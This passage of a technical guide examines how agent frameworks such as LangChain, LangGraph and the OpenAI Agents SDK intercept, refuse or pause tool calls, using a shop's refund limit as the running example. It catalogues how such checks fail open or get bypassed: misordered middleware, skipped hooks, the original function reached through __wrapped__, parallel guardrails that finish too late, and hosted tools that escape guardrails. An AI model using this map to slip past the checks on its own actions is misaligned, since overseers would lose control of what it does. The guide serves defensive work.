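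One remedy is to have LangChain add the handler automatically, so that each request doesn't have to supply it. LangChain keeps a list of handlers that it adds to every callback manager it sets up, as long as a context variable holds the handler or a chosen environment variable is set. A handler on this list applies to every tool that LangChain runs in the process, provided that its variable is set there. It still doesn't apply to code that calls the refund function without going through LangChain.

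### When a callback is a veto

The table shows what happens to the $900 refund under each combination, assuming that the handler raises an exception other than `NotImplementedError`.

| Handler method | `raise_error` | How the agent runs | Does the handler receive the tool event? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or coroutine | False (default) | Either way | Yes | Shop pays $900 |
| Ordinary | True | Either way | Yes | No payment |
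| Coroutine | True | Asynchronously | Yes | No payment |
| Coroutine | True | Synchronously | Yes | Shop pays $900 |
| Ordinary or coroutine | Either | Either way | No | Shop pays $900 |

*Before the Tool Call* is right about the second and third rows, where `on_tool_start` holds the tool until the check has finished and can prevent it from running. But under the paper's own definition of pre-action authorization, a call must not execute unless the decision is "allow", and the decision must be "deny" if the policy is unavailable. A callback meets these conditions only if the developer has changed a default, matched the handler type to the run type, and attached the handler where it reaches every tool. The person who writes the policy may control none of these choices.

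Mellafe Zuvic writes that "a callback return value is not a fail-closed veto", which is true because LangChain never uses the return value. The statement does not cover exceptions, which can block a tool call. This does not affect the audit's broader finding about LangChain's defaults, because a developer has to add and configure the handler. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of agents that hand tasks to other agents, independently reached the same conclusion using different methods.

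Security vendors also differ on whether to block calls in callbacks. Enkrypt AI offers a LangChain callback handler that can block sensitive tools, with a separate mode that only logs violations. Arcjet uses its callback handlers only for recording and refuses calls in middleware and other checkpoints, reasoning that LangChain ignores what a handler returns. That reason is incomplete, since a handler can still block a call by raising an exception, but Arcjet's approach is safer because one missing line of configuration turns a callback's refusal into a warning that may go unread.

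### Keeping an independent record of tool calls

Callbacks work well for recording what the agent did, while a separate hook enforces the rule. A logging handler can store the tool's name and arguments when `issue_refund` starts, then its output or error when the call ends. The run identifier links the two entries, and the parent identifier shows which agent run made the call.

The shop can compare the callback log with the enforcement hook's decisions and the payment company's statement. If the log shows that a $900 refund started but the hook has no decision for it, the call did not pass through the hook. If the statement contains a refund that the log lacks, the refund was made outside LangChain or in a run that the callback handler did not reach. A refund with a start entry but no end or error entry may have gone through just before a crash, so someone should check with the payment company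 before retrying it.

The order of handlers can affect whether refused calls are logged. In a synchronous run, an exception from a handler with `raise_error` set prevents LangChain from calling the handlers after it. In an asynchronous run, an exception from an inline handler prevents the remaining handlers from starting. If a callback also enforces the limit, the logger should therefore come first in the list, and in asynchronous runs it should be inline too.

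A logger can usually keep the default `raise_error` setting, so a full disk does not stop customer service. If the shop must have a record of every refund, a non-coroutine logger with `raise_error` set to `True` will stop any refund it cannot record.

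## LangChain middleware and wrapped tools

A callback can stop a refund only by raising an exception, which LangChain may log and ignore. Middleware is more direct because a `wrap_tool_call` hook can block the refund by not calling the tool's function.

### Hooks between steps and hooks around a call

LangChain divides middleware hooks into two styles. Node-style hooks (`before_agent`, `before_model`, `after_model` and `after_agent`) run between the steps of the agent's loop. Each receives the conversation's current state and can return changes to it. It can also return a `jump_to` instruction, which moves the run to the model, the tools or the end.

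Wrap-style hooks (`wrap_model_call` and `wrap_tool_call`) surround a single model or tool call. Each receives a request and the function that carries it out, usually named `handler`. If a `wrap_tool_call` hook doesn't call `handler`, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives whatever result the hook returns. If the hook calls `handler` three times for a payment tool, the tool could make three payments.

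A refund check could be an `after_model` hook, like LangChain's built-in limit on the number of tool calls. Supermodel Tools' *after_model()*, a copy of the limit's code, shows that the hook reads the calls in the model's latest message and separates those within the limit from those over it. By default, LangChain answers the excess calls with error messages and runs the others. However, code that runs later can change a call that an `after_model` hook has approved. Another hook can also jump to the tools, skipping any `after_model` hooks that have not run yet. A `wrap_tool_call` hook surrounds the tool itself, so jumping to the tools doesn't skip it.

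The `wrap_model_call` hook can restrict which tools the model is offered, and LangChain suggests using it to filter tools by the user's permissions. The shop could hide `issue_refund` from visitors who have not signed in. For a signed-in customer, the model would still choose the refund amount, so the shop also needs a check on each call.

### A refund check that fails closed

The hook below enforces the result of the shop's decision function, `decide`. When `decide` allows a refund, it adds the amount to the day's total in the same database step.

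```python
@wrap_tool_call
def refund_policy(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    try:
        decision = decide(call["name"], call["args"], request.runtime.context)
    except Exception:
        decision = "refuse"
    if decision == "allow":
        return handler(request)
    return ToolMessage(
        content="Refused. The tool did not run.",
        tool_call_id=call["id"], name=call["name"], status="error",
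    )
```

Suppose the model requests $900 for order A-1041. `decide` returns "ask a person", so the hook returns a `ToolMessage`, LangChain's type for a tool result, without calling `handler`. The model can then tell the customer that the tool did not run. One of LangChain's tests, which Supermodel Tools reproduces, uses the same pattern. The hook lets a call through only if the decision is exactly "allow", so it also refuses calls when the decision is misspelled or missing, or when it is "ask a person" and the shop has not yet added an approval gate.

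The `try` block contains only the decision. If it also contained `handler(request)`, and the payment company sent the money but its reply timed out, the hook would catch the timeout and wrongly tell the model that the tool did not run. LangGraph also uses an exception to pause a run for human approval, so code that asks for approval has to go outside the `try` block. Otherwise, the hook would catch that exception and refuse the call instead of pausing.

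`decide` should not assume that `amount` is a number, because `request.tool_call` holds the arguments as a plain dictionary. If the model supplies the text "900", comparing it with 200 raises an error in Python, and the hook refuses the call. The hook reads the tool's name from the call because the request's `tool` field can be empty, according to LangChain's *ToolCallRequest*. `decide` should refuse any name that is not on its list, because LangChain lets middleware register new tools while an agent is running, and these may include tools the developer did not review before launch.

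This example has only a synchronous version. If someone starts the agent with `ainvoke`, LangChain raises a `NotImplementedError` instead of running the tool unchecked. Supermodel Tools' *wrap_tool_call()* shows that LangChain also raises this error when a synchronous run reaches a hook that has only an asynchronous version. If a callback raised the same error, LangChain would log it and run the tool anyway. An agent that runs both synchronously and asynchronously needs a middleware class with both versions, and both should call the same `decide` function so that they apply the same rules.

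The hook turns an error in `decide` into a refusal, following LangChain's advice not to let middleware errors crash the agent. According to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call*, exceptions from the hook propagate unless the developer has configured error handling on ToolNode, the dispatcher. By default, LangChain turns errors about invalid arguments into messages for the model and re-raises execution errors, which stops the run. With `handle_tool_errors=True`, the model receives a message for every error. Under either setting, the refund doesn't go out if the check fails before the hook calls `handler`.

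LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* describes a component that departs from the general advice. The developer writes a function that returns text for the errors the model should see, and any other error stops the run. LangChain recommends that this text name the error type and omit the original message, which may contain sensitive details. Refusals need the same care, because if the hook replied that the shop had already refunded $870 today, the model could tell the customer.

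Some packages fail open by default. The PyPI page *langchain tool args validation middleware* describes middleware that checks a tool call's arguments, including against rules the developer adds, and asks the model to correct them up to two times. If the call still breaks a rule after that, the default setting is "pass", so a $900 refund that breaks a rule would still reach the tool. Developers who use the package for enforcement should change the setting to "raise".

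### What an outer layer can miss

An agent usually has several pieces of middleware, which the developer passes as a list. LangChain runs `before_*` hooks in list order and `after_*` hooks in reverse. Wrap-style hooks nest, with the first in the list outermost and the last closest to the tool.

An inner layer can change arguments after an outer check has approved them. Suppose middleware that adds $25 for return postage to every refund comes after the refund check in the list. The model requests $190, the check approves $190, and the tool pays $215. With the order reversed, the check would receive $215 and send the refund to a person. The outer check can't detect the change afterwards by looking at its own request, because LangChain creates a new request when a layer changes something and leaves the original as it was. An outer log would also show $190 for the same reason.

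An inner layer can replace the tool as well as its arguments. Supermodel Tools' *wrap_tool_call()* reproduces part of a LangChain test in which middleware supplies the tool to run. An outer check could therefore approve a call to `look_up_order` based on its name, and the inner layer could still run a different function.

An inner layer can also change a tool's result before the outer layers receive it. In another LangChain test that Supermodel Tools reproduces, the middle of three layers runs the tool, discards its result and returns its own message. Suppose an outer policy counts each refund toward a daily limit and subtracts it from the total whenever it receives an error message. If an inner layer reported a successful payment as an error, the total would be too low. The policy should subtract the refund only after the payment company confirms that it made no payment.

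The request contains the tool object, so an outer middleware layer could bypass the innermost check by running the tool directly instead of calling `handler`. Reviewers should search the agent's middleware for such calls. A check inside the tool itself also prevents this bypass, because it runs even when the tool is called directly.

LangChain advises placing critical middleware first in the list, which has opposite effects for the two styles of hook. The first `after_model` hook in the list runs last, after the others have made their changes. The first `wrap_tool_call` hook is outermost and receives the arguments before any inner layer changes them. That position suits a check that must stop a call before other middleware acts on it, for example by sending customer data to an outside logging service. A refund limit belongs last, where it receives the same arguments as the tool. If the shop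 needs both checks, only the inner one should add to the daily total.

This reasoning does not apply to every framework. According to TanStack, its JavaScript library TanStack AI uses the first decision that any middleware returns about a tool call and skips the remaining middleware for that call. Changing the arguments counts as a decision, so the refund check has to come before the postage code or it would not run.

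### Retries and the $1,000 daily limit

By default, LangChain's `ToolRetryMiddleware` retries a failed tool call up to two times, so one request from the model can run a tool three times. It waits about one second before the first retry and two seconds before the second.

Suppose the model requests a $150 refund. The payment company receives all three attempts, but its replies time out. It pays once if the refund carries an idempotency key and three times if it doesn't. The table compares the total that `decide` records with the total the shop pays.

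| Order, outermost first | Total before the refund | Total recorded | Total paid without a key | Total paid with a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, retry | $300 | $450 | $750 | $450 |
| Policy, retry | $800 | $950 | $1,250 | $950 |
| Retry, policy | $300 | $750 | $750 | $450 |
| Retry, policy | $800 | $950 | $950 | $950 |

With the policy outside the retries, `decide` runs once while the tool runs three times. This order therefore requires a key, because without one the shop can pay out $1,250 on a day when its records show $950.

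With the retries outside the policy, `decide` runs before each attempt, and the shop stays within its limit even without a key. But if the shop uses a key, the recorded total may be too high. If the total starts at $300, three attempts at a single $150 refund use $450 of the daily allowance, and later customers may be denied money they are owed. If it starts at $800, the first attempt brings it to $950 and the second fails the check. The model then receives a message that the tool did not run, although the customer has already been paid.

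The shop can fix this by giving `decide` the same key it gives the payment company. If `decide` has already recorded that key with the same order and amount, it allows the attempt without adding to the total. If the amount is different, `decide` refuses the attempt. The shop can then put the retries outside the policy and check the final arguments on every attempt, while still recording and paying only $150.

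The application should create this key for the refund itself and not reuse the tool call's identifier. That identifier stays the same while the middleware retries, but after the last timeout, the model receives an error message and may request the refund again. The new request has a new identifier, so the payment company would treat it as a second refund.

A simpler option is to retry only tools that are harmless to repeat. `ToolRetryMiddleware` accepts a list of tools, so the shop can include `look_up_order` and leave out `issue_refund`. Staff can then check with the payment company when a refund times out.

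A policy inside the retries should refuse a call by returning a message. The retry middleware repeats a call after any exception it does not recognize, so raising an exception could make the same check run three times. Versions differ in how they treat exceptions that the developer has excluded from retries. In the February 2026 code for Supermodel Tools' `wrap_tool_call()` (in `tool_retry.py`), the middleware could turn such an exception into a message for the model, but the current reference specifies that the exception propagates immediately. Custom retry code also needs checking, because one example in LangChain's source retries whenever a tool result has the status "error", which would include such a refusal.

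The daily total belongs in a database that all conversations share. LangChain's built-in tool call limit cannot replace it. That limit counts requests after each model reply, so it counts three attempts at the same call as one, and it does not add up dollars. It also counts only within a single run or conversation, whereas the $1,000 limit covers all customers. The agent's state is a poor place for the total for the same reason. In LangChain's example of a counter kept in state, the code that starts the agent also sets the counter's initial value.

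LangChain recommends placing `ToolErrorMiddleware` outside the retry middleware and setting the retry middleware to re-raise the error after its last attempt. LangChain's *toolErrorMiddleware* gives the same order for JavaScript. The shop's list would therefore be error handling, retries, then the refund policy.

LangChain also advises testing each piece of middleware independently, but those tests cannot reveal that the pieces are in the wrong order. The shop should test the complete agent with a fake payment function that records a payment and then times out, and compare the number of payments, the recorded total and the message the model receives.

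### Wrapped tools

The shop can also put the check inside the tool's own function, using a decorator:

```python
def guarded(fn):
    @functools.wraps(fn)
    def checked(order_id, amount):
        args = {"order_id": order_id, "amount": amount}
        if decide("issue_refund", args, current_customer()) != "allow":
            raise RefundRefused()
        return fn(order_id, amount)
    return checked

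@tool
@guarded
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund part or all of an order."""
    ...
```

Python applies the decorator nearest the function first, so `guarded` adds the check before `tool` turns the checked function into a LangChain tool. `functools.wraps` copies the name, description and argument types that LangChain needs for the schema. If `decide` raises an exception, the last line of `checked` doesn't run, so the check fails closed.

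Other code that imports `issue_refund` also gets the checked version, including code outside the agent's loop, where a customer may not have been set. In that case, `current_customer()` should raise an error, because a default customer could give a background script permission it shouldn't have.

Raising an exception suits this wider use, because a script might treat a returned message as a successful refund. Inside the agent, `ToolErrorMiddleware` can turn `RefundRefused` into a message for the model. The retry middleware should exclude either that exception or the refund tool.

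The original function still exists after wrapping, and `functools.wraps` stores a reference to it in `__wrapped__`, so other code in the process can call it without the check. Developers are more likely to bypass the check by accident if the original keeps its own name. Docs.rs' *a1-ai 2.8.0* describes a package that verifies an agent's authority before running a tool. In its example, the original tool is `execute_trade` and the wrapped one is `secured`. If a developer put `execute_trade` in the agent's tool list by mistake, the agent could trade without the check. Reusing the original name for the wrapped version, as the decorator above does, prevents this mistake.

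A LangChain tool can have separate synchronous and asynchronous functions. Wrapping only the synchronous one leaves the asynchronous one unchecked, so the developer has to wrap and test both.

Middleware and wrapped tools leave different gaps as the shop's code grows:

| | `wrap_tool_call` middleware | Wrapped tool |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | Tools that the agent's dispatcher runs | Every call to the wrapped function, inside or outside the agent |
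| A colleague adds a tool | Refused until someone writes a rule, if the policy denies by default | Unchecked until someone wraps it |
| A colleague builds another agent | Unchecked until someone adds the middleware | Checked if the agent uses the wrapped tools |
| Arguments | May change in an inner layer | Those the function receives, after the schema check |
| Context | Conversation state, the call's identifier and data from the application | The arguments and whatever else the application supplies |
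| Retries | Depends on the order of the list | Checks every attempt |

The wrapped tool is a better place than middleware to check a refund's amount and the daily total, because it is closer to the payment. Middleware is better for refusing unknown tools, because a developer adds it once per agent.

The PyPI page for *langchain-tool-guard* describes a package that offers both middleware and wrapped tools, and runs both checks if a developer installs both. If the shop did this with `decide`, a $150 refund would be counted twice and add $300 to the daily total, unless `decide` detected the repeated key. The package couldn't enforce the shop's limits, because its input rules cover web addresses, file paths and text, not amounts. It also has no default input policy, so a new tool has no input check until someone writes one.

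### How three packages intercept tool calls

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs, connects to LangChain through the `before_model` and `after_model` hooks. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* explains that the toolkit's checks run on every pass through the agent's loop. If the check on a model's reply fails, the middleware replaces the reply with a message that contains no tool calls, so no tool runs.

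This middleware could stop a refund in time, but its checks read only the text of a message. A tool call's arguments, including the $900 amount, are in a separate field that the checks don't cover. They also don't examine what tools return, which can contain injected instructions. NVIDIA recommends checking the final reply to the customer, but by then the payment has gone out. A reply that consists only of a tool call often has no text, and some checks wrongly flag the empty text as a violation. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn off output checks, but it warns that this also removes the protection for tool results. The shop could use the middleware to screen conversations, but it would need a separate check for refunds.

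Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit examines each call's arguments. In an April 2026 post, Microsoft describes it as a layer between an agent and tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also has adapters for more than 20 frameworks, including LangChain. Before each call runs, ordinary code compares it with written rules and allows it, denies it or requires approval. The toolkit can also scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspect what tools return.

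To show why such a layer is needed, Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent that had safety instructions only in its prompt, and reports a policy violation rate of 26.67%. That figure measures the weakness of prompt instructions, not how well the toolkit blocks attacks. The toolkit doesn't yet connect separate calls, so it would not flag a suspicious series of individually permitted refunds. To enforce the daily limit, the shop would have to keep the total itself and make it available to the rule.

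A third design intercepts the call before LangChain's middleware can act on it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. A developer adds two lines of code that modify the installed model libraries while the program runs. When a model's reply contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server, called the gateway, and waits for a decision.

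The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, including nested structures, and compares it with 22 patterns for attacks such as database commands hidden in a query. It then applies the developer's own policies, blocks calls that break one, and makes other high-risk calls wait up to five minutes for a person.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS in three ways:

- **Attacks.** It blocked all 48 attacks in a set based on known techniques.
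- **Legitimate calls.** It wrongly flagged 6 of 500, or 1.2%. All six were database queries whose ordinary use of "OR" resembled an attack.
- **Speed.** Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

The attack result shows that the system detects the kinds of text its patterns describe, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants. A fraudulent $900 refund need not contain any suspicious text. The shop could write a policy that caps `amount` at $200, but the published policies check one call at a time and would not account for the day's total.

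Because AEGIS checks the model's reply, LangChain middleware can still change the arguments afterwards. In the postage example, the refund would pass the AEGIS check at $190, but the shop would pay $215. AEGIS also does not cover calls made outside the modified libraries. A shop using AEGIS would still need a check at the refund function. It should also test what happens when the gateway is unavailable, which the published evaluation did not measure.

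## Guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer attach a check called a tool guardrail to a tool, such as one that issues refunds. The SDK also has input guardrails, which examine what the customer writes, and output guardrails, which examine the agent's final answer. Only a tool guardrail receives the refund amount before the payment goes out.

### When each guardrail runs

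Suppose the shop splits its support agent in two. A reception agent reads the customer's message and passes refund requests to a refund agent, which has the `issue_refund` tool and answers the customer. In the SDK, this transfer is a handoff. After one such handoff, the refund agent's model requests an `issue_refund` call for $900.

| Guardrail | When it runs | In this conversation |
|---|---|---|
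| Input guardrail on the reception agent | If that agent is first | Runs on the customer's message |
| Input guardrail on the refund agent | If that agent is first | Never runs |
| Output guardrail on the reception agent | If that agent gives the final answer | Never runs |
| Output guardrail on the refund agent | If that agent gives the final answer | Runs after the payment |
| Tool guardrail on `issue_refund` | On every call to that tool | Runs before the payment |

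A fraud check written as an input guardrail on the refund agent would work as long as customers reached that agent directly. If a colleague later put the reception agent in front of it, the check would stop running without raising an error.

An input guardrail is a function that receives the same input as the agent and returns a result with a `tripwire_triggered` field. If the field is true, the SDK raises an exception and stops the run. The function often uses a small, cheap model to classify the message, as in OpenAI's example, which checks for math homework.

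The homework example in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version of the SDK, has its condition reversed, so the check stops every message except homework. The condition is correct in OpenAI's general developer guide. Both versions fail open if the classifier returns no answer, because the JavaScript comparison then evaluates to false and the message goes through. A fraud check should trip unless the classifier has explicitly classified the message as safe.

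An output guardrail runs too late to stop a refund, but if it compares the reply with the payment records, it can catch a reply that promises the customer money the shop never sent.

### When the payment arrives before the check finishes

By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, so the model starts work before the check has finished. For example, if the check takes 800 milliseconds to find that a message is fraudulent, the model is already working on that message during that time.

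| Time | Parallel mode (default) | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The check and the model start | The check starts |
| 500 ms | The model calls `issue_refund` | The check is still running |
| 700 ms | The payment goes through | The check is still running |
| 800 ms | The check trips and the SDK stops the run | The check trips and the model never starts |
| Result | The shop has paid | No payment |

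In parallel mode, the application receives an exception and might tell the customer that it blocked the request, even though the payment has already gone through. Code that catches this exception should check for a completed payment before it replies or restarts the run.

Whether the check stops the refund also depends on how fast it runs. If it took 400 milliseconds, the SDK could stop the run before the model requested the refund. A parallel check can therefore pass every test and still let a refund through when the classifier is slow.

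A developer turns on blocking mode with `run_in_parallel=False` in Python or `runInParallel: false` in JavaScript. The model then starts only after the check has passed, so with the same timings, a legitimate refund goes through at 1,500 milliseconds instead of 700. The delay occurs once per run, and the shop saves the cost of the model call when the check trips. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel mode when speed matters more.

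Two releases have changed parallel mode. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a Python SDK fix for streamed runs, in which the application receives output as the model produces it. The SDK now stops running tools in these runs once it detects that an input guardrail has tripped. In the timeline, that is 100 milliseconds too late to stop the payment. NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13* lists a JavaScript fix that makes non-streamed runs wait for parallel input guardrails "before resolving turn". If resolving a turn includes running the tools the model requested, this would hold back the payment. However, when Arcjet reviewed OpenAI's documentation on September 25, 2026, the documentation still warned that tools may already have run. Blocking mode is the safer choice for any agent that can move money.

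Even in blocking mode, an input guardrail examines only the message that starts the run. If that message is harmless but the notes that `look_up_order` later returns contain an injected instruction, the guardrail won't catch it. Arcjet describes teams that add an input guardrail and then ask why the refund tool still ran, when the guardrail had only screened the text and nothing had authorized the call.

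### The three outcomes of a tool guardrail

A tool guardrail that runs before the tool can return one of three results:

- **Allow.** The call moves on to the tool's next guardrail or, if there are no more, to the tool.
- **Reject with a message** (`reject_content` in Python, `rejectContent` in JavaScript). The SDK skips the tool and sends the message to the model, and the run continues.
- **Raise an error** (`raise_exception` or `throwException`). The SDK stops the run.

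Rejecting with a message suits the $900 refund because the agent can then explain the refusal and keep helping the customer. Raising an error makes more sense when the call suggests that an attacker controls the conversation.

When a tool has several guardrails, their order matters because "allow" only passes the call to the next one. If the guardrail that adds a $150 refund to the daily total runs before one that rejects the call, the total will include a refund the shop never paid. The guardrail that keeps the total should run last.

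A tool guardrail can also run after the tool, with the same three outcomes. Rejecting at that point replaces the tool's result with a message but doesn't undo what the tool did. Rejecting the result of `issue_refund` would hide a completed payment from the model, which might request the refund again. For `look_up_order`, rejection is useful for withholding card details or suspicious text from the model.

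A guardrail's own code can also fail. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the documentation for a commercial add-on to the SDK, advises Python developers not to raise exceptions from a tool guardrail. The exception may stop the whole run, or the SDK's default error handler may catch it. When a function tool crashes, that handler tells the model that an error occurred, according to OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of the Python guide to tools. The guardrail should catch its own errors and return a rejection so that the refusal is predictable.

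When Arcjet's add-on can't evaluate the policy, its tool check denies the call by default, but its direct check on the customer's text allows the message. Testing one check during an outage therefore doesn't show how the other will behave.

### Calls that tool guardrails do not cover

Tool guardrails apply to function tools, which are the developer's own functions turned into tools by the SDK. The Python guide, also called *Guardrails*, and *ガードレール*, OpenAI's Japanese edition of the JavaScript guide, list the exceptions.

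| Call without a tool guardrail | Where it runs | Where the shop can put a check |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff to another agent | The SDK's separate handoff code | On the receiving agent's function tools |
| Hosted tools: web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation, hosted MCP | OpenAI's servers | In the tool's settings or the service it contacts |
| Built-in computer, shell and file-patching tools | Usually the developer's own environment | In the code the developer supplies to carry out the action |
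| Another agent used as a tool, through `Agent.as_tool()` | A nested run | On the nested agent's function tools |

Hosted MCP matters most for the shop. Suppose the payment company offers a refund tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the shop connects it as a hosted tool, the refund call runs from OpenAI's servers, where tool guardrails can't check it. A guardrail can check the call if the shop's own process connects to the MCP server. Arcjet reports that OpenAI's documentation now extends tool guardrails to local MCP servers if the developer configures them there. Changing how the shop connects to the payment company could therefore remove the refund check even if nobody edits the guardrail.

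The shell tool's controls similarly depend on where it runs. When it runs locally, the developer supplies the function that executes each command, and that function can refuse to run it. When it runs in a container on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI instructs developers not to supply that function or an approval rule. Developers can still turn off the container's network access or restrict it to a list of domains, which would stop the container from reaching the payment company.

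An agent used as a tool has no direct setting for tool guardrails. A developer can instead write a function tool that starts the nested agent and attach guardrails to that function tool. Those guardrails would receive only the task, such as "refund the lamp", because the nested agent's model generates the refund amount later. `issue_refund` would therefore still need its own check.

For workflows where one agent manages others, OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect". This placement also suits the refund check in LangChain.

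### The separate OpenAI Guardrails library

OpenAI also publishes OpenAI Guardrails, a library that is not part of the Agents SDK. OpenAI labels the Python version a preview and describes it as a wrapper for its Python client. The library includes ready-made checks, such as moderation, URL filtering and personal data detection. Developers use a configuration file to choose which checks run before the model call, in parallel with it, or on its output.

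When a check finds a violation, the library raises an exception by default. If the check itself fails to run, for example because of an invalid model name, the library reports no violation and continues, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. A typo in the configuration can therefore disable a check while the agent appears to work normally.

By default, execution continues when a guardrail check can't run. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", which is confusing because Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires the opposite. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` raises an exception instead.

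The library offers `GuardrailAgent` as a replacement for the Agents SDK's ordinary agent class. It runs its prompt injection detector before and after each tool call, and its other checks on the agent's input and output. If the detector flags a tool call, `GuardrailAgent` by default rejects the call with a message and lets the run continue. Setting `block_on_tool_violations=True` stops the run instead. OpenAI shows the strict error setting on the client, so a developer who uses `GuardrailAgent` should deliberately enter an invalid model name and confirm that the agent stops.

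The detector can't replace the refund rule because it checks whether a tool call matches what the user wants, and a $900 refund matches what a dishonest customer who asks for $900 wants. The library's other ready-made checks examine text, so none of them would track the shop's daily total.

### A configuration for the refund rule

The shop can enforce its limits with a tool guardrail that uses the same `decide` function as the LangChain examples:

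```python
@tool_input_guardrail
def refund_limit(data):
    try:
        args = json.loads(data.context.tool_arguments)
        decision = decide("issue_refund", args, data.context.context)
    except Exception:
        decision = "refuse"
    if decision == "allow":
        return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.allow()
    return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.reject_content(
        "Refused. The tool did not run."
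    )

@function_tool(tool_input_guardrails=[refund_limit])
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund part or all of an order."""
    ...
```

`data.context.context` holds application data that the model can't change, such as the signed-in customer. The arguments arrive as JSON text, which the guardrail parses separately from the SDK, so the results can differ. For example, if the model writes the amount as the text "150", the SDK may convert it to a number for the function, while `decide` receives text and the guardrail refuses the refund. This inconveniences the customer but doesn't lose the shop any money.

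OpenAI's example tool guardrail replaces missing arguments with an empty set and continues. That works for a check that searches for forbidden text, but a refund without an amount should fail, so the code above doesn't replace missing arguments.

The SDK can also set a minimum and maximum for an argument in the tool's schema. A minimum above zero makes sense, but a maximum of $200 would block larger refunds even after a person had approved them. The guardrail as written also refuses these refunds until the shop adds an approval gate with the SDK's `needs_approval` setting.

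The SDK supports timeouts only for asynchronous functions. If `issue_refund` is asynchronous and exceeds its time limit, the SDK by default sends the model a timeout message. The model may then request the refund again after it has already been issued, so the refund needs an idempotency key, as it did with LangChain's retries. Setting `timeout_behavior="raise_exception"` stops the run instead, so the application can check with the payment company whether the refund was issued.

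Like a wrapped tool, the guardrail covers every agent that uses this version of `issue_refund`, but not tools that a colleague adds later. To catch those, the shop can write a short check that stops the application at start-up if any agent has a tool that has no guardrail and is not on a list of harmless tools. If the shop also screens customers' messages with an input guardrail, that guardrail should go on the reception agent in blocking mode.

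OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 of the Python SDK on November 24. Guardrail behavior has changed between versions, so the shop should repeat its tests after each upgrade. The tests should use a fake payment function and check that no payment results from a $900 request through the reception agent, or from a $150 request while the database with the daily total is down.

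## Pausing for a person's approval

For the $900 refund, `decide` returns "ask a person", but the hooks built so far can only refuse the refund. An approval gate has to hold it while a manager considers it, perhaps overnight, and then pay exactly what the manager approved, only once. Frameworks do this by saving the run and continuing it later. This can go wrong if code runs again when the run continues, or if other actions go ahead during the pause.

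### LangGraph's interrupt, step by step

A LangGraph program is a graph of functions, called nodes, that read and update a shared state. A node, or a tool running inside one, pauses by calling `interrupt()`. The developer must supply a checkpointer, which saves the state, and a thread ID, which identifies the saved run. In production, the checkpointer should write to a database so that the pause survives a restart.

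Suppose this node pays the customer $25 for return postage and then asks about the refund:

```python
def refund(state):
    pay(state["order_id"], 25)        # return postage
    answer = interrupt({"order_id": state["order_id"], "amount": 900})
    if answer == "approve":
        pay(state["order_id"], 900)
```

LangChain documents how a pause works. Applied to this node, it goes as follows.

1. The node pays $25 and calls `interrupt()` with the details of the refund.
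2. `interrupt()` raises a special exception. LangGraph catches it, saves the state, and returns the details to the application, which shows them to a manager.
3. The run waits, with no time limit.
4. The manager approves. The application starts the graph again with the same thread ID and `Command(resume="approve")`.
5. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line, so the node pays another $25.
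6. This time `interrupt()` returns "approve", and the node pays $900.

The customer receives $950 instead of $925. If the manager had rejected the refund, the customer would still have received $50. A daily total that the node updated before the pause would also count the refund twice.

Putting the postage payment after `interrupt()` or in a separate node fixes this. If a node starts a nested graph and that graph pauses, the earlier code in the outer node also runs again. Effects placed after the pause still need an idempotency key, because the program could crash after paying $900 but before the node finishes, and a retry would then pay again.

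If a node calls `interrupt()` twice, an answer can go to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to calls by their order. Suppose the first call is for a refund question and runs only if the refund is over the limit, while the second is for a store-credit question and always runs. The manager approves the refund, but the shop raises the limit above the refund amount during the pause. When the node runs again, it skips the first call, and LangGraph applies the manager's "approve" to the store-credit question. Limiting each node to one question avoids this.

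### Pausing one call or the whole batch

LangChain provides approval middleware, so developers who use its standard agent do not have to call `interrupt()` themselves. The OpenAI Agents SDK has a similar setting on each tool, `needsApproval` in JavaScript and `needs_approval` in Python. LangChain and the OpenAI SDK differ in what else they pause while a tool call awaits approval.

Suppose the model's reply contains two calls, `issue_refund` for $900 and `send_email` with the text "Your $900 refund is on its way". Only the refund needs approval.

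| Approval gate | When it pauses | Does the email wait? |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain middleware, `"batched"` mode (default) | After the model's reply, before any tool runs | Yes |
| LangChain middleware, `"per_call"` mode | When the refund call starts | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, approval setting on `issue_refund` | Before the refund call | No, in tests of version 0.17.7 |

LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. An upgrade could therefore change which actions wait for approval, even if nobody edits the agent. A team that relies on the whole batch waiting should set `interrupt_mode="batched"` explicitly.

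Even in batched mode, rejecting the refund does not stop the email. The email needs no approval, so it would still go out when the run continues, and the customer would be told to expect money that the manager has just refused. The email should depend on the manager's decision. To ensure this, `issue_refund` could send the confirmation itself after the payment. Alternatively, the policy hook could refuse any `send_email` call in the same reply as a refund that needs approval, and the model could write the email in a later reply, after receiving the decision.

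The shop's configuration for the middleware could look like this:

```python
HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_mode="batched",
    interrupt_on={
        "issue_refund": {
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
            "when": lambda r: not 0 < r.tool_call["args"]["amount"] <= 200,
        },
    },
)
```

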